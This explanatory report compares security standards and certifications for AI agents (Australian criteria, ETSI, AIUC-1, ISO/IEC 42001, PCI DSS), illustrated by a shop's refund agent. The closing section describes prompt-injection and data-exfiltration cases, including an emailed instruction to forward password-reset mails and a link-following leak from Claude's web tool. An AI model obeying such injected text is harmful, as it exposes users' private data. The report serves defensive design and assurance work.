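There are 14 criteria that agencies must meet and 11 that they should meet. An existing requirement to decommission retired systems securely also applies to AI agents. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to confirm that data quality, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy before moving beyond early design or experiments.

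The Digital Transformation Agency derives the statements from nine "drivers", each describing a risk. In nearly all of them, the cause of the risk is a missing or badly chosen control. For example, the driver for continuous monitoring is "lack of continuous monitoring". This is close to circular, and it doesn't help an agency decide whether the control matters for its own agent. A threat such as an attacker slowly poisoning the agent's memory would be more useful, because the agency could check whether its agent is exposed to it.

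Some of the grades are odd. Agencies must evaluate whether an agent chooses the right tool and how it uses its memory, but selecting its tools, limiting access to them and managing its memory are only recommended. The driver that mentions injection attacks leads to AGT.7, which has no mandatory criteria.

The criteria also require less than they appear to. The Digital Transformation Agency says the notes under each criterion are not mandatory unless it specifies otherwise. One required criterion is "Identify guardrails and constraints", but the advice to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs is in the notes. Under a literal reading, an agency could meet this criterion by identifying suitable limits, even if it enforced none of them. That can't be the intent, but an auditor would have trouble showing that the agency had failed the criterion.

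The rule on oversight is firmer because the Digital Transformation Agency uses "must" in the note itself. Agencies must keep a human in the loop, approving actions, or on the loop, watching and intervening when needed. An agency could therefore let an agent return overpaid licence fees without a human approving each payment, provided someone was watching and could intervene.

### Departures from the Australian criteria

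An agency that skips a "must" fails to meet the standard. Neither the standard's introduction nor the eight statements for agents contain a procedure for exemptions or require a written reason for skipping a "should". The 14 "musts" bind only agencies that choose to adopt the standard, because its use is only "strongly recommended" in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, part of the government's AI policy.

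The Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case assessment* comes closest to tailoring. It sets out how far the general standard applies depending on who built the system. If an outside supplier largely builds and manages the system, the requirements on design and monitoring apply in full. Those on data, training, evaluation and integration become "conditional", so meeting them may require an agreement with the supplier or rigorous testing. The standard does not apply to incidental uses of AI, such as a grammar checker.

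This does not cover threats that cannot arise. An agency with a single agent is still subject to a mandatory criterion on exchanging data between agents. It would presumably write "not applicable", but no rule specifies when it may do so.

The policy itself is mandatory and does require some documentation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to document whether each new use of AI falls within the policy and, if it does, to complete a full impact assessment. For a high-risk use, the agency must report the proposed mitigations and residual risks to its accountable official, put a board or senior executive in charge, and review the use at least once a year. That report may reveal a missing control if someone notices the risk it leaves. But the report is organised around risks, so an agency can complete it without listing the criteria it skipped.

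The Digital Transformation Agency handles departures more strictly in its *Digital Experience Policy Exemption Guide*. An agency that can't meet a standard for digital services must name the criteria it can't apply, explain why and supply evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency may refuse the exemption, and it keeps an internal register of exemptions. Extending this procedure to the 14 "musts" would give them a rule for omissions, although the register would be more useful if it were public. Formal exclusion records, like those used in ISO management standards, are another option.

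### The European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the Five Eyes agencies list as further reading, also has graded provisions. The drafting rules of ETSI, a European standards body, use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, much like Australia's two grades. The document, EN 304 223, became a full European Standard in December 2025. It builds on an April 2025 specification (ETSI, 2025) that divides 13 principles into 72 items that organisations can track.

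ETSI (2026) covers AI systems in general, including generative AI, so an agent built on a language model should fall within its scope. The risks it lists as reasons for the guidance include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and both matter for agents. The refund agent's owner could use it for the model and its data, but would need a more specific source for limits on tools and payments.

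ETSI says the standard supports the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act. However, EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for its national edition, which suggests that following the standard does not by itself establish compliance with EU law.

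## AIUC-1: a certifiable standard with mandatory and optional controls

AIUC-1 is a private standard that leads to a certificate. An outside auditor checks the controls, testers attack the agent, and the certificate can help the company get insurance. By contrast, a company that follows the Five Eyes or Singapore guidance can offer customers little more than its own assurances about its agent.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, publishes the standard. According to Fortune (2025), the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that it has since raised $40 million.

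### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC reproduces the requirements from its release of 15 July 2026 in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Under each requirement, AIUC lists things a company "should" do and things it "may" do. Counting these statements, and leaving out two retired requirements, gives the following totals:

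| Domain | Requirements | "Should" | "May" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 | Limit the agent's access to data |
| B. Security | 10 | 25 | 17 | Detect adversarial input |
| C. Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 | Test before deployment |
| D. Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 | Log the system's activity |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse |
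| **Total** | **51** | **118** | **66** | |

In AIUC-1, the "should" statements seem to be what an auditor expects, while AIUC calls the "may" statements supplemental. This wording is confusing because ETSI and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency use "should" for recommendations.

Published totals for AIUC-1's requirements differ because the standard keeps changing. It once had 51 requirements, but AIUC merged two of them into others in the first quarter of 2026, leaving 49. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, and LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* both give that total. AIUC has since added one requirement on leaked credentials and another on insecure code, bringing the total back to 51. A secondary account gives 130 controls, half of them optional. That figure may be a count of numbered pieces of evidence, some of which cover several statements.

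The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the controls map to threats in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. But each company must write its own list of risks, with severity levels, and several requirements depend on that list, including one for outside tests of the additional risks the company lists. If the shop with the refund agent never lists excessive refunds, the testers may not look for them under that requirement.

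### From an unauthorised refund to the evidence

AIUC happens to use a refund agent to illustrate its method. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The aim is that it can use only approved tools, within the limits set for its identity and task. Requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, covers the controls, and D004 covers the tests. The shop could supply evidence like this:

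| Item | Evidence AIUC names | What the shop could show |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and validate tool calls | The list of four permitted tools, and the payment service's check that the order belongs to the customer |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | The $200 limit per refund and the $1,000 daily ceiling |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of every refund, with the order number and amount |
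| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval of sensitive actions | An employee's approval of refunds above $100 |
| D004.1 | An outside test of tool calls | Results of attempts to obtain false refunds or other customers' data |

Testers must repeat the D004 test at least every three months. The assessment report records what they found, what the company fixed and what risk remains. AIUC leaves the decision on whether that risk is acceptable to the institution using the agent.

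D003 requires limits but doesn't specify how high they can be. Suppose the shop had no daily ceiling and allowed 100 refunds an hour of up to $200 each. It would have both a rate limit and a transaction limit but could still lose $20,000 an hour. A customer who relies on the certificate should therefore ask for the actual limits.

### What a certified agent may lack

AIUC-1 makes several familiar controls optional besides human approval of sensitive actions. Giving each agent its own identity and making logs tamper-evident are both supplemental. Some whole requirements are optional too, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across risk categories, and letting users pause or stop the agent. AIUC requires plans for handling failures, and gives the ability to freeze the system as an example of what they might include. A certified company can therefore probably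 shut its agent down, but its users may not be able to stop it themselves.

Making human approval optional is defensible because nobody can usefully approve thousands of small refunds, and AIUC argues that value limits and automated monitoring can also control consequential actions. Making tamper-evident logs optional seems harder to justify for an agent that moves money, since an attacker who takes over the agent has a reason to alter its logs.

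The mandatory parts of other requirements cover less than their stated aims. A004 is about preventing AI systems from leaking trade secrets, but its only "should" is to give users guidance, such as telling employees not to type secrets into AI tools. Technical detection of leaks is a "may". F002 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and its only "should" is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a company can meet it without testing its own agent for such misuse.

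### How a requirement drops out

Whether a requirement applies depends on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and where the company uses it. A questionnaire covering particular capabilities helps determine which requirements apply. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page on ai-era.pages.dev, dates the questionnaire to the first quarter of 2026. The refund agent, for example, writes no code, so the requirement on insecure generated code serves no purpose for it.

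AIUC's filing does not specify what a company must show to have a requirement ruled out. The evidence can be simple when the reason is that the agent lacks a capability. Sensiba, an audit firm, says that an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and from these the auditor should be able to tell whether the agent can run code or send messages. That is a firmer basis for omitting a control than the likelihood scores in Singapore's ARC framework, where a team can remove a control by judging an attack improbable.

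Exclusions based on how a company uses its agent need more care, because the use can change. For example, a supplier with only one customer doesn't need a control that separates customers' data. Once it signs a second customer, that exclusion is no longer justified, even if the agent hasn't changed. A useful record would include the fact that justifies the exclusion and the change that would invalidate it.

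A company doesn't seem to need a reason for leaving out an optional requirement or a supplemental control. AIUC describes these as applying when a company selects them, and in its filing it mentions no written justification for omitting them. If a company leaves out tamper-evident logs, a buyer therefore can't tell whether it considered them. An ISO Statement of Applicability would record the reason.

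The choice of which agent to certify matters more than any single exclusion. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to certify, and with which tools and data. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but that filing does not bind the companies AIUC certifies. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that companies with several agents typically start with the one that poses the highest risk, but a vendor that wanted an easy certificate could start with its least risky agent.

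### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC updates the standard every three months. In the first quarter of 2026 it modified 26 requirements, according to ai-era.pages.dev, and began labelling evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. The standard now also covers voice agents, for example by specifying an audio notice at the start of a call.

The second-quarter update focused on connections to other systems. MCP Shield, a vendor's guide, says AIUC extended its rules on authentication and encryption to MCP connections and to links between agents. AIUC also applied its rules on authorising, validating and logging tool calls more directly to MCP tools.

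AIUC made one requirement, E009, mandatory in the same update. It requires a company to monitor and log third parties' access to its systems. MCP Shield links the change to the fact that MCP servers and other companies' agents can appear while an agent is running. This reason makes sense for an agent that picks up new tools as it works, because nobody can vet a supplier in advance without knowing who it will be. It applies much less to the refund agent, which has four fixed tools.

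E009 also provides less protection than its promotion suggests. It requires companies to record connections and access, but alerts about unusual access are supplemental. A company could meet the requirement yet not discover a malicious server in its logs until a month later.

By July, AIUC was addressing coding agents. A008, the new requirement on credentials, covers passwords and access keys that users paste into prompts or that an agent writes into code. B010 covers common security flaws in generated code, including references to software packages that don't exist.

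Control numbers can change as well. MCP Shield lists authentication and encrypted transport as B008.2 and B008.3, but AIUC's July filing numbers them B008.1 and B008.2. AIUC seems to have renumbered them, so a contract requiring "B008.3" may now refer to a different control. AIUC avoids this problem for whole requirements by not reusing the numbers of retired ones.

Frequent updates have allowed AIUC to write rules for MCP already, whereas NIST does not expect to finish its overlays until 2027. The drawback is that "AIUC-1 certified" means different things at different times. If one vendor passed its audit in March 2026 and a competitor passed in August, both could advertise the same certificate in September, although only the competitor had to meet the mandatory version of E009. AIUC does not say in its filing how soon a certified company must meet a new requirement.

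The agent may change faster than the standard. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent after changes such as new models, prompts, tools or permissions. If the shop added a voucher tool a week after the audit, its certificate would be out of date. AIUC also recommends that assurance records state the configuration assessed, the version of the criteria, and the date and scope of testing. A customer should ask for all of these and the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser notes.

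AIUC warns that certifying a provider does not show that a particular agent is properly configured in a customer's deployment. For example, if a shop bought a certified refund agent and raised its refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the supplier's certificate would not cover the higher limit, even if the certificate were current.

### The audit and the tests

Schellman estimates that certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. After scoping, AIUC's team helps the company find gaps and set up a technical environment. The auditor collects evidence, AIUC tests the agent, and the company fixes any problems found in the tests. The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The company chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited. Sensiba (2026) has had full accreditation since 4 November 2026.

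The amount of testing varies widely. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests for an agent that interviews the accounting firm's staff to gather their expertise. These included tests for hallucination, harmful content and prompt injection.

The number of tests means little without the number of failures, and even a perfect result does not rule out future failures. Suppose an agent resisted 900 randomly chosen prompt injections without a single failure. At a 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.33%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 500 such injections would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. KPMG's 900 tests covered several kinds of risk, so they provide weaker evidence about any one of them. CFO Dive reports that Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certification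 "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risk.

Six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outside experts. AIUC currently runs the technical evaluations itself, so the tester is independent of the vendor but not of the standard or the certificate. If AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, they will probably miss it in every certified agent. AIUC warns in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

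### Does insurance make the certificate more reliable?

AIUC's founders argue that if AIUC insures the agents it certifies, it has a reason to demand controls that work, because it loses money when they fail. ElevenLabs says its certification made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy. Neely expects premiums to improve companies' practices faster than any framework document would, because an insurer has to put a price on failures such as data leaks.

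Supporters also cite earlier safety standards. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, compares AIUC-1 to the safety listings that made electrical wiring less likely to cause fires, and to crash-test ratings for cars. These examples show that safety standards can help a technology spread, but they are weaker evidence that one company should write the standard, run the tests and sell the insurance.

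AIUC does all three, and Zeltser regards this as the most serious question about the certificate. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. Auditors have a similar incentive to be lenient, since a company that finds one too strict can hire another the next year. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance.

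Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Suppose it earns $20,000 from certifying an agent and insures that agent for $1 million. Suppose also that overlooking a weak control raises the yearly chance of a full loss from 1% to 3%. If AIUC bears the whole loss, its expected cost rises by $20,000 a year, which cancels the fee. If it passes 90% of the loss to other insurers, its expected cost rises by $2,000, and AIUC profits from overlooking the weak control.

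AIUC's incentive to test also depends on the policy terms. If the insurance excludes prompt injection, AIUC loses nothing when an injection succeeds, and its incentive to test for it largely disappears. AIUC also faces no direct loss when a certified agent has no policy, although a scandal could still hurt its reputation. A customer who wants to rely on the insurance argument therefore needs to know who pays, up to what amount and with which exclusions.

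Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on a new certification in October 2026. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' widely used report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership may lead to stricter audits, but the conflict of interest will remain as long as AIUC tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

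The best test of the founders' argument would be whether certified agents have fewer losses than similar agents without a certificate. Neither AIUC in its filing nor Zeltser in his review gives figures on this. Useful figures would take time to collect, because serious losses are rare. If 5% of uncertified agents had a serious loss each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 900 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. Companies that seek certification may also already be more careful, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of certification.

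AIUC could publish useful evidence much sooner by releasing records of incidents and near misses involving the agents it insures. It has urged the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying such events, including which control prevented or limited the loss. Records classified this way would help show whether AIUC's mandatory controls work and whether optional ones, such as human approval and tamper-evident logs, should become mandatory.

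## Recording omitted controls: the ISO/IEC 42001 Statement of Applicability

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, has to justify in its Statement of Applicability any controls it excludes. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate, by contrast, can leave out an optional control without writing down why. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) has the identical text.

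### From risks to the statement

Under NIST's rules, an organisation starts with a baseline and tailors it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it starts with its own risks and uses a list of controls only as a check:

1. The organisation assesses its AI risks, including the consequences for individuals and society.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs.
3. It compares those controls with a reference list, Annex A, to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one.
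4. It adds any controls that it needs and Annex A lacks.
5. It writes the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
6. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

The standard gives two examples of valid reasons for excluding a control: the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, or external requirements such as laws do not call for it.

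Annex A has 38 controls, and most of them concern management. They include having an AI policy, assessing the system's impact on people, recording where data came from and keeping event logs. None specifically covers messages between agents or payments. The shop could therefore account for every control in Annex A without mentioning that its refund agent pays out money without human approval.

A note in the standard offers a way around this by letting an organisation justify excluding controls that it set for itself. The shop could adopt a second reference list, such as the controls in Singapore's addendum, and account for them in the same document. This is optional, because the standard requires a comparison only with Annex A.

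Annex B of the standard gives advice on how to implement each control, but organisations don't have to justify ignoring that advice. As with the notes to Australia's criteria, an organisation can adopt a control in name and skip most of the detail.

### What came from ISO/IEC 27001, and what auditors check

The Statement of Applicability comes from ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. The Bureau of Indian Standards dates that standard to 2005 and its latest edition to 2022. The 2022 edition's Annex A has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

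ISO/IEC 42001 kept ISO/IEC 27001's sequence of risks, controls, comparison and statement, but dropped the useful requirement that the statement record whether each necessary control has been implemented. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* quotes this requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 still requires organisations to implement their controls, but a shop could list a daily refund limit as necessary and a reader couldn't tell from the statement that nobody had built it yet. Adding a status column would solve this.

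Outside auditors use the statement as a guide. DEWR's *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a note from Australia's employment department, describes auditors walking around an organisation to check that its controls work as stated. Auditors can't check everything. SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), a consultant's commentary, explains that they sample the controls that the organisation says it has fully implemented.

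An exclusion would not be in that sample. The auditor may accept the reason for it as plausible without checking the facts. If the shop writes that it has only one agent, the auditor should ask to see the configuration.

ISO/IEC (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. The new standard covers conflicts of interest, audit time and surveillance between full audits. Between the auditor's visits, the organisation must run internal audits and reassess its risks whenever it makes a significant change. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so an organisation can be certified without anyone having attacked the agent to test it, as AIUC's testers do.

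### Four reasons for leaving out a control

ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify what evidence an exclusion needs. That should depend on the reason, and most omissions have one of four:

| Reason | Evidence | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat cannot arise | Configuration or code showing that the agent lacks the relevant part | A new tool, agent or source of data |
| Another party runs the control | A contract that names the control, and a test or audit report for the settings in use | A new supplier, or changed settings |
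| A compensating control replaces it | A comparison of what each control prevents, and test results for the substitute | A failed test, or a change to the substitute |
| Someone accepts the risk | An estimate of the largest loss, and a signature from a person with authority over that much money | The expiry date, an incident or a larger possible loss |

As with AIUC-1, the easiest reason to check is that the threat cannot arise. For example, under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, a business that stores no card numbers can mark the rules on protecting stored card numbers as not applicable. This reason does not apply when the threat is only unlikely. If the shop skips tamper-evident logs because it thinks nobody will alter them, it has accepted a risk, and someone should sign for it.

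A control that a supplier runs is still necessary, so the shop should list it as applicable and name the supplier. Under PCI DSS, a business that outsources its payments remains responsible for making sure that the supplier protects the card data. With agents, the shop and the supplier may each assume that the other runs the control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules. A shop that bought an agent built on such a platform could write "the supplier filters incoming text" when nobody had switched the filter on.

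Compensating controls are the hardest to judge. ISO's auditing guidance, which SecAware quotes, allows an organisation to exclude an Annex A control if it uses its own variation instead. The quoted passage doesn't specify how good the variation must be, but PCI DSS does.

### The payment card worksheet

PCI DSS is a baseline for businesses that handle card data. A business may use a compensating control only if a documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. It then fills in a worksheet with six fields:

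1. The constraint.
2. The compensating control, and how it meets the aim of the original.
3. The aim of the original control, and the aim that the substitute achieves.
4. Any additional risk from not having the original.
5. How the business tested the substitute.
6. How it will keep the substitute working.

The constraint has to be real. *All About INFI*, a set of PCI council slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield, does not accept poor planning or business convenience to please customers as constraints.

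The substitute must provide a similar level of defence and go "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements. A business can't count something that PCI DSS already requires for the same item. For example, if it sends administrators' passwords unencrypted, it can't offer strong passwords and lockouts as the substitute, because these are already mandatory and don't stop anyone from intercepting a password. A substitute also can't make up for a task that the business missed in the past.

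An assessor reviews every compensating control each year. An assessor who helped design a control cannot assess it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's June 2026 announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

A business that could meet a requirement but prefers another method can use a separate route, the customized approach. It requires a risk analysis and test results for each control. Businesses that assess themselves can't use it, and the council recommends it only for organisations with a dedicated risk management function.

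The council also published a supplement on the security of AI systems in September 2026, which Malone announced in *Just Published* (2026). The council's supplements do not add requirements to PCI DSS, so the worksheet is still the stricter model for recording omissions.

### Two entries for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has adopted a list of agent controls that includes authenticating messages between agents and approving every refund. It wants to leave out both. Its first entry could look like this:

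| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Authenticate messages between agents |
| Decision | Excluded because the threat cannot arise |
| Justification | The shop runs one agent, which cannot delegate work or contact another agent |
| Evidence | Configuration of 1 December 2026, showing one model and four tools; network rules that allow connections only to the model provider and the order, payment and email services |
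| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Expiry | 1 December 2027 |
| Reopen if | The shop adds an agent or a tool; the supplier's software starts to split work between several agents |

The supplier's software is on the list because an update could introduce extra agents without any decision by the shop.

The entry should also be limited to messages between the shop's own agents. A customer may use an AI assistant to write the complaint, so the refund agent may already be receiving emails from other agents. The shop often couldn't tell, since for 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Authentication between the shop's own agents would not help with these emails. The shop has to treat them like any other text from a stranger, and the entry should refer to the controls for such text.

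The second entry is harder to justify. Suppose the shop decides to have no approval before payment, even for refunds above $100:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Human approval of every refund |
| Decision | Replaced by compensating controls, with a residual risk that the owner accepts |
| Constraint | None that makes approval impossible; it would delay refunds requested at night and at weekends |
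| Aim of the original | A person can stop a false refund before the money leaves |
| Compensating controls | A $200 cap on each refund; a $1,000 limit in any 24 hours; an alert to the head of finance when the total passes $600; a 72-hour period in which staff can cancel a refund before the bank sends it |
| Largest possible loss | 5 × $200 = $1,000 a day |
| Test | On 1 December 2026, the shop sent 20 simultaneous requests for $200 to a test system, which accepted five |
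| Maintenance | Repeat the test each month and after every change to the payment service |
| Owner | Head of finance |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 |
| Reopen if | The shop raises a limit, changes the model or adds a way to pay; staff confirm a false refund; an alert goes unanswered for a day; the shop will close for more than 72 hours |

The $1,000 figure is for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent on a day with no genuine refunds. Five refunds at the cap use up the limit, and the payment service rejects the sixth.

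This depends on how the shop has programmed the limit. If the total reset at midnight, an attacker could take $1,000 at 11.55 p.m. and another $1,000 ten minutes later. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this. The payment service could also approve 20 simultaneous requests and pay out $4,000 if it checked them all against the day's total before recording any of them. The test in the entry checks for this fault.

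The cancellation period must be longer than the longest time when nobody is watching. Suppose an attack starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday. The attacker can take $1,000 in refunds on each of the three evenings. With a 24-hour cancellation period, staff could cancel only Sunday's refunds, and the shop would lose $2,000. With 72 hours, they could cancel the refunds from all three evenings. The entry still lists the loss as $1,000 a day, because the shop recovers the money only if someone reads the alert and acts on it.

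The alert could also miss smaller thefts. If genuine refunds come to about $350 a day, an attacker could take almost $250 a day without passing $600, or up to $7,500 in 30 days, so the shop should also keep its evening review of the full list. The $1,000 figure doesn't cover leaks of customers' data, which need their own entry.

This entry would fail the PCI council's test for compensating controls because the shop's real reason is convenience. An employee could approve an ordinary day's ten $35 refunds in about 20 minutes, but customers who write at night would have to wait. If the shop's baseline already requires transaction limits, as AIUC-1 does, the cap and the daily limit also don't count as compensation. Only the alert and the cancellation period would go beyond the existing requirements.

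ISO/IEC 42001 has no such test, so the shop can still record the decision. The 72-hour period makes the decision defensible because a person can stop a false refund before the money leaves, which was the purpose of approval. Card refunds usually take several days to arrive anyway, so few customers would notice the delay. Without that period, the shop could accurately record the omission only as risk acceptance.

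### How an assurance case differs

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long used them for systems like railway signalling and nuclear plants. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each.

For the refund agent, the main claim could be that false refunds cannot cost the shop more than $1,000 a day. That is true if three other claims are:

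- Every refund goes through the payment service.
- The payment service enforces the limit, even when requests arrive together.
- The agent's account cannot change the limit.

The shop could support these with its network rules, the test with 20 requests and a list of the account's permissions. A list of exclusions probably wouldn't lead anyone to check those permissions, because the shop hasn't excluded any control on them. The assurance case covers whether the remaining controls are enough, which a list of missing controls doesn't show.

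An assurance case can also reveal exclusions that look reasonable separately in the list but are not reasonable together. Suppose the shop leaves out both tamper-evident logs and approval because the alert would expose false refunds. If the software calculates the alert from the agent's log, an attacker who can alter the log can hide the refunds and prevent the alert. In an assurance case, the writer has to show that the log is reliable, because the claim that staff will notice an attack depends on it.

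The writer of an assurance case sets out to prove that the system is safe, and so may accept weak evidence or miss a way for the argument to fail. Someone else should look for flaws in the argument. An assurance case also takes more work than a list, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an assurance case. A small organization could reasonably write a one-page case for its largest possible loss and use the Statement of Applicability for everything else.

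### What organisations disclose

Outsiders can rarely see which controls an agent has, let alone why its developer left others out. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of their 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found none for 135 of the 240 combinations of agent and topic, or 56%. The share with no information was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

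| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation documented | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent documented | 20 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No compliance standards documented | 5 |

Developers publish certificates much more readily than test results. All but five of the agents had documented compliance with at least one standard, such as SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001. HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses build their own agents, lists several certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but it doesn't publish the method or results. A buyer can therefore know that a developer was audited and still not know which safeguards its agent lacks.

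These figures measure what developers disclose, not how well their agents are protected. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a developer may have good controls that it keeps private. Only four developers sent substantive comments on their products' entries. The index therefore distinguishes "None found" (no public information) from "None" (confirmed absence) and "Not applicable". A buyer needs the same distinction when comparing suppliers, and a published Statement of Applicability could provide it.

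Some companies publish their Statement of Applicability. SAP, the German business software company, offers its ISO/IEC 42001 statement on its website. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), from a Dutch software company, shows whether each control applies, why, and whether the company has implemented it. The reason it gives for having security policies, "Required to define and execute the ISMS" (information security management system), would be true of almost any company.

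### Do the records become paperwork?

Visma Verzuim's wording illustrates the common objection that organisations write these statements for the auditor and learn nothing from them. ISO's own guidance has at times encouraged this. SecAware quotes a 2022 draft of a related standard that would let an organisation give one justification for all its included controls, that the risk assessment found them necessary. The organisation could then say it had implemented them all, with no further analysis. SecAware concludes that the statement is supplementary evidence, which an organisation can produce after it has made the real decisions.

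The objection is strongest for inclusions. A stock reason for including a control does little harm, because the control is in place whatever the stated reason, but a stock reason for an exclusion can hide a mistake. An organisation short of time should therefore write one sentence to cover all its routine inclusions and concentrate on the exclusions.

SecAware also points out that the statement has readers besides the auditor. Managers can use it to see why the organisation rejected a control, and customers can check whether it has considered the risks that affect them. Both uses require entries that are specific enough to check, such as "The agent has four tools, and none of them contacts another agent".

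Neither SecAware nor DEWR gives figures on whether organisations that keep such records have fewer incidents. The argument for keeping them is that they take little effort and that a specific entry can prompt someone to review a change that would otherwise go unreviewed. Even a good entry is useless if nobody rereads it, and an expiry date helps only if someone receives a reminder. The shop can automate part of this, for example by setting its deployment software to block a second agent until someone has reopened the entry on message authentication.

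## Short rules that limit what an agent can combine or damage

An organisation can carefully record every control it omits and still miss a danger that was never on its list of threats. Some security researchers therefore start from what an agent can do instead. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, designers should prevent forbidden actions and data flows "regardless of their cause". If the shop's payment service sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, that limit holds whether an attacker hijacks the refund agent or the model makes a mistake, so the shop doesn't have to predict which will happen.

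### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Anyone who can get text to such an agent may be able to make it find private data and send it to them. In Willison's example, a stranger emails somebody's assistant and asks it to forward password-reset emails and then delete them.

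Developers can easily combine the three by accident. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, because the image's address can contain the stolen text. One GitHub connector had all three abilities by itself. It could read private code, read public issues that strangers can write, and publish changes.

Willison argues that the only reliable fix is to remove one of the three, and that outgoing communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. One example in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) is Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests, but hidden instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

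It is hard to block every route by which an agent can leak data. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following the links that spelled them out. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

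### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't cover an injected email that triggers a false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers both. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
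- It changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or "another reliable means of validation", which Meta does not define. Under comply or explain, an organisation could write down a reason and go ahead without supervision, but this rule does not allow that.

A new session starts with an empty prompt, so it contains nothing the agent read earlier. An agent can also switch properties within a session if it never completes the chain from hostile text to harmful action. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

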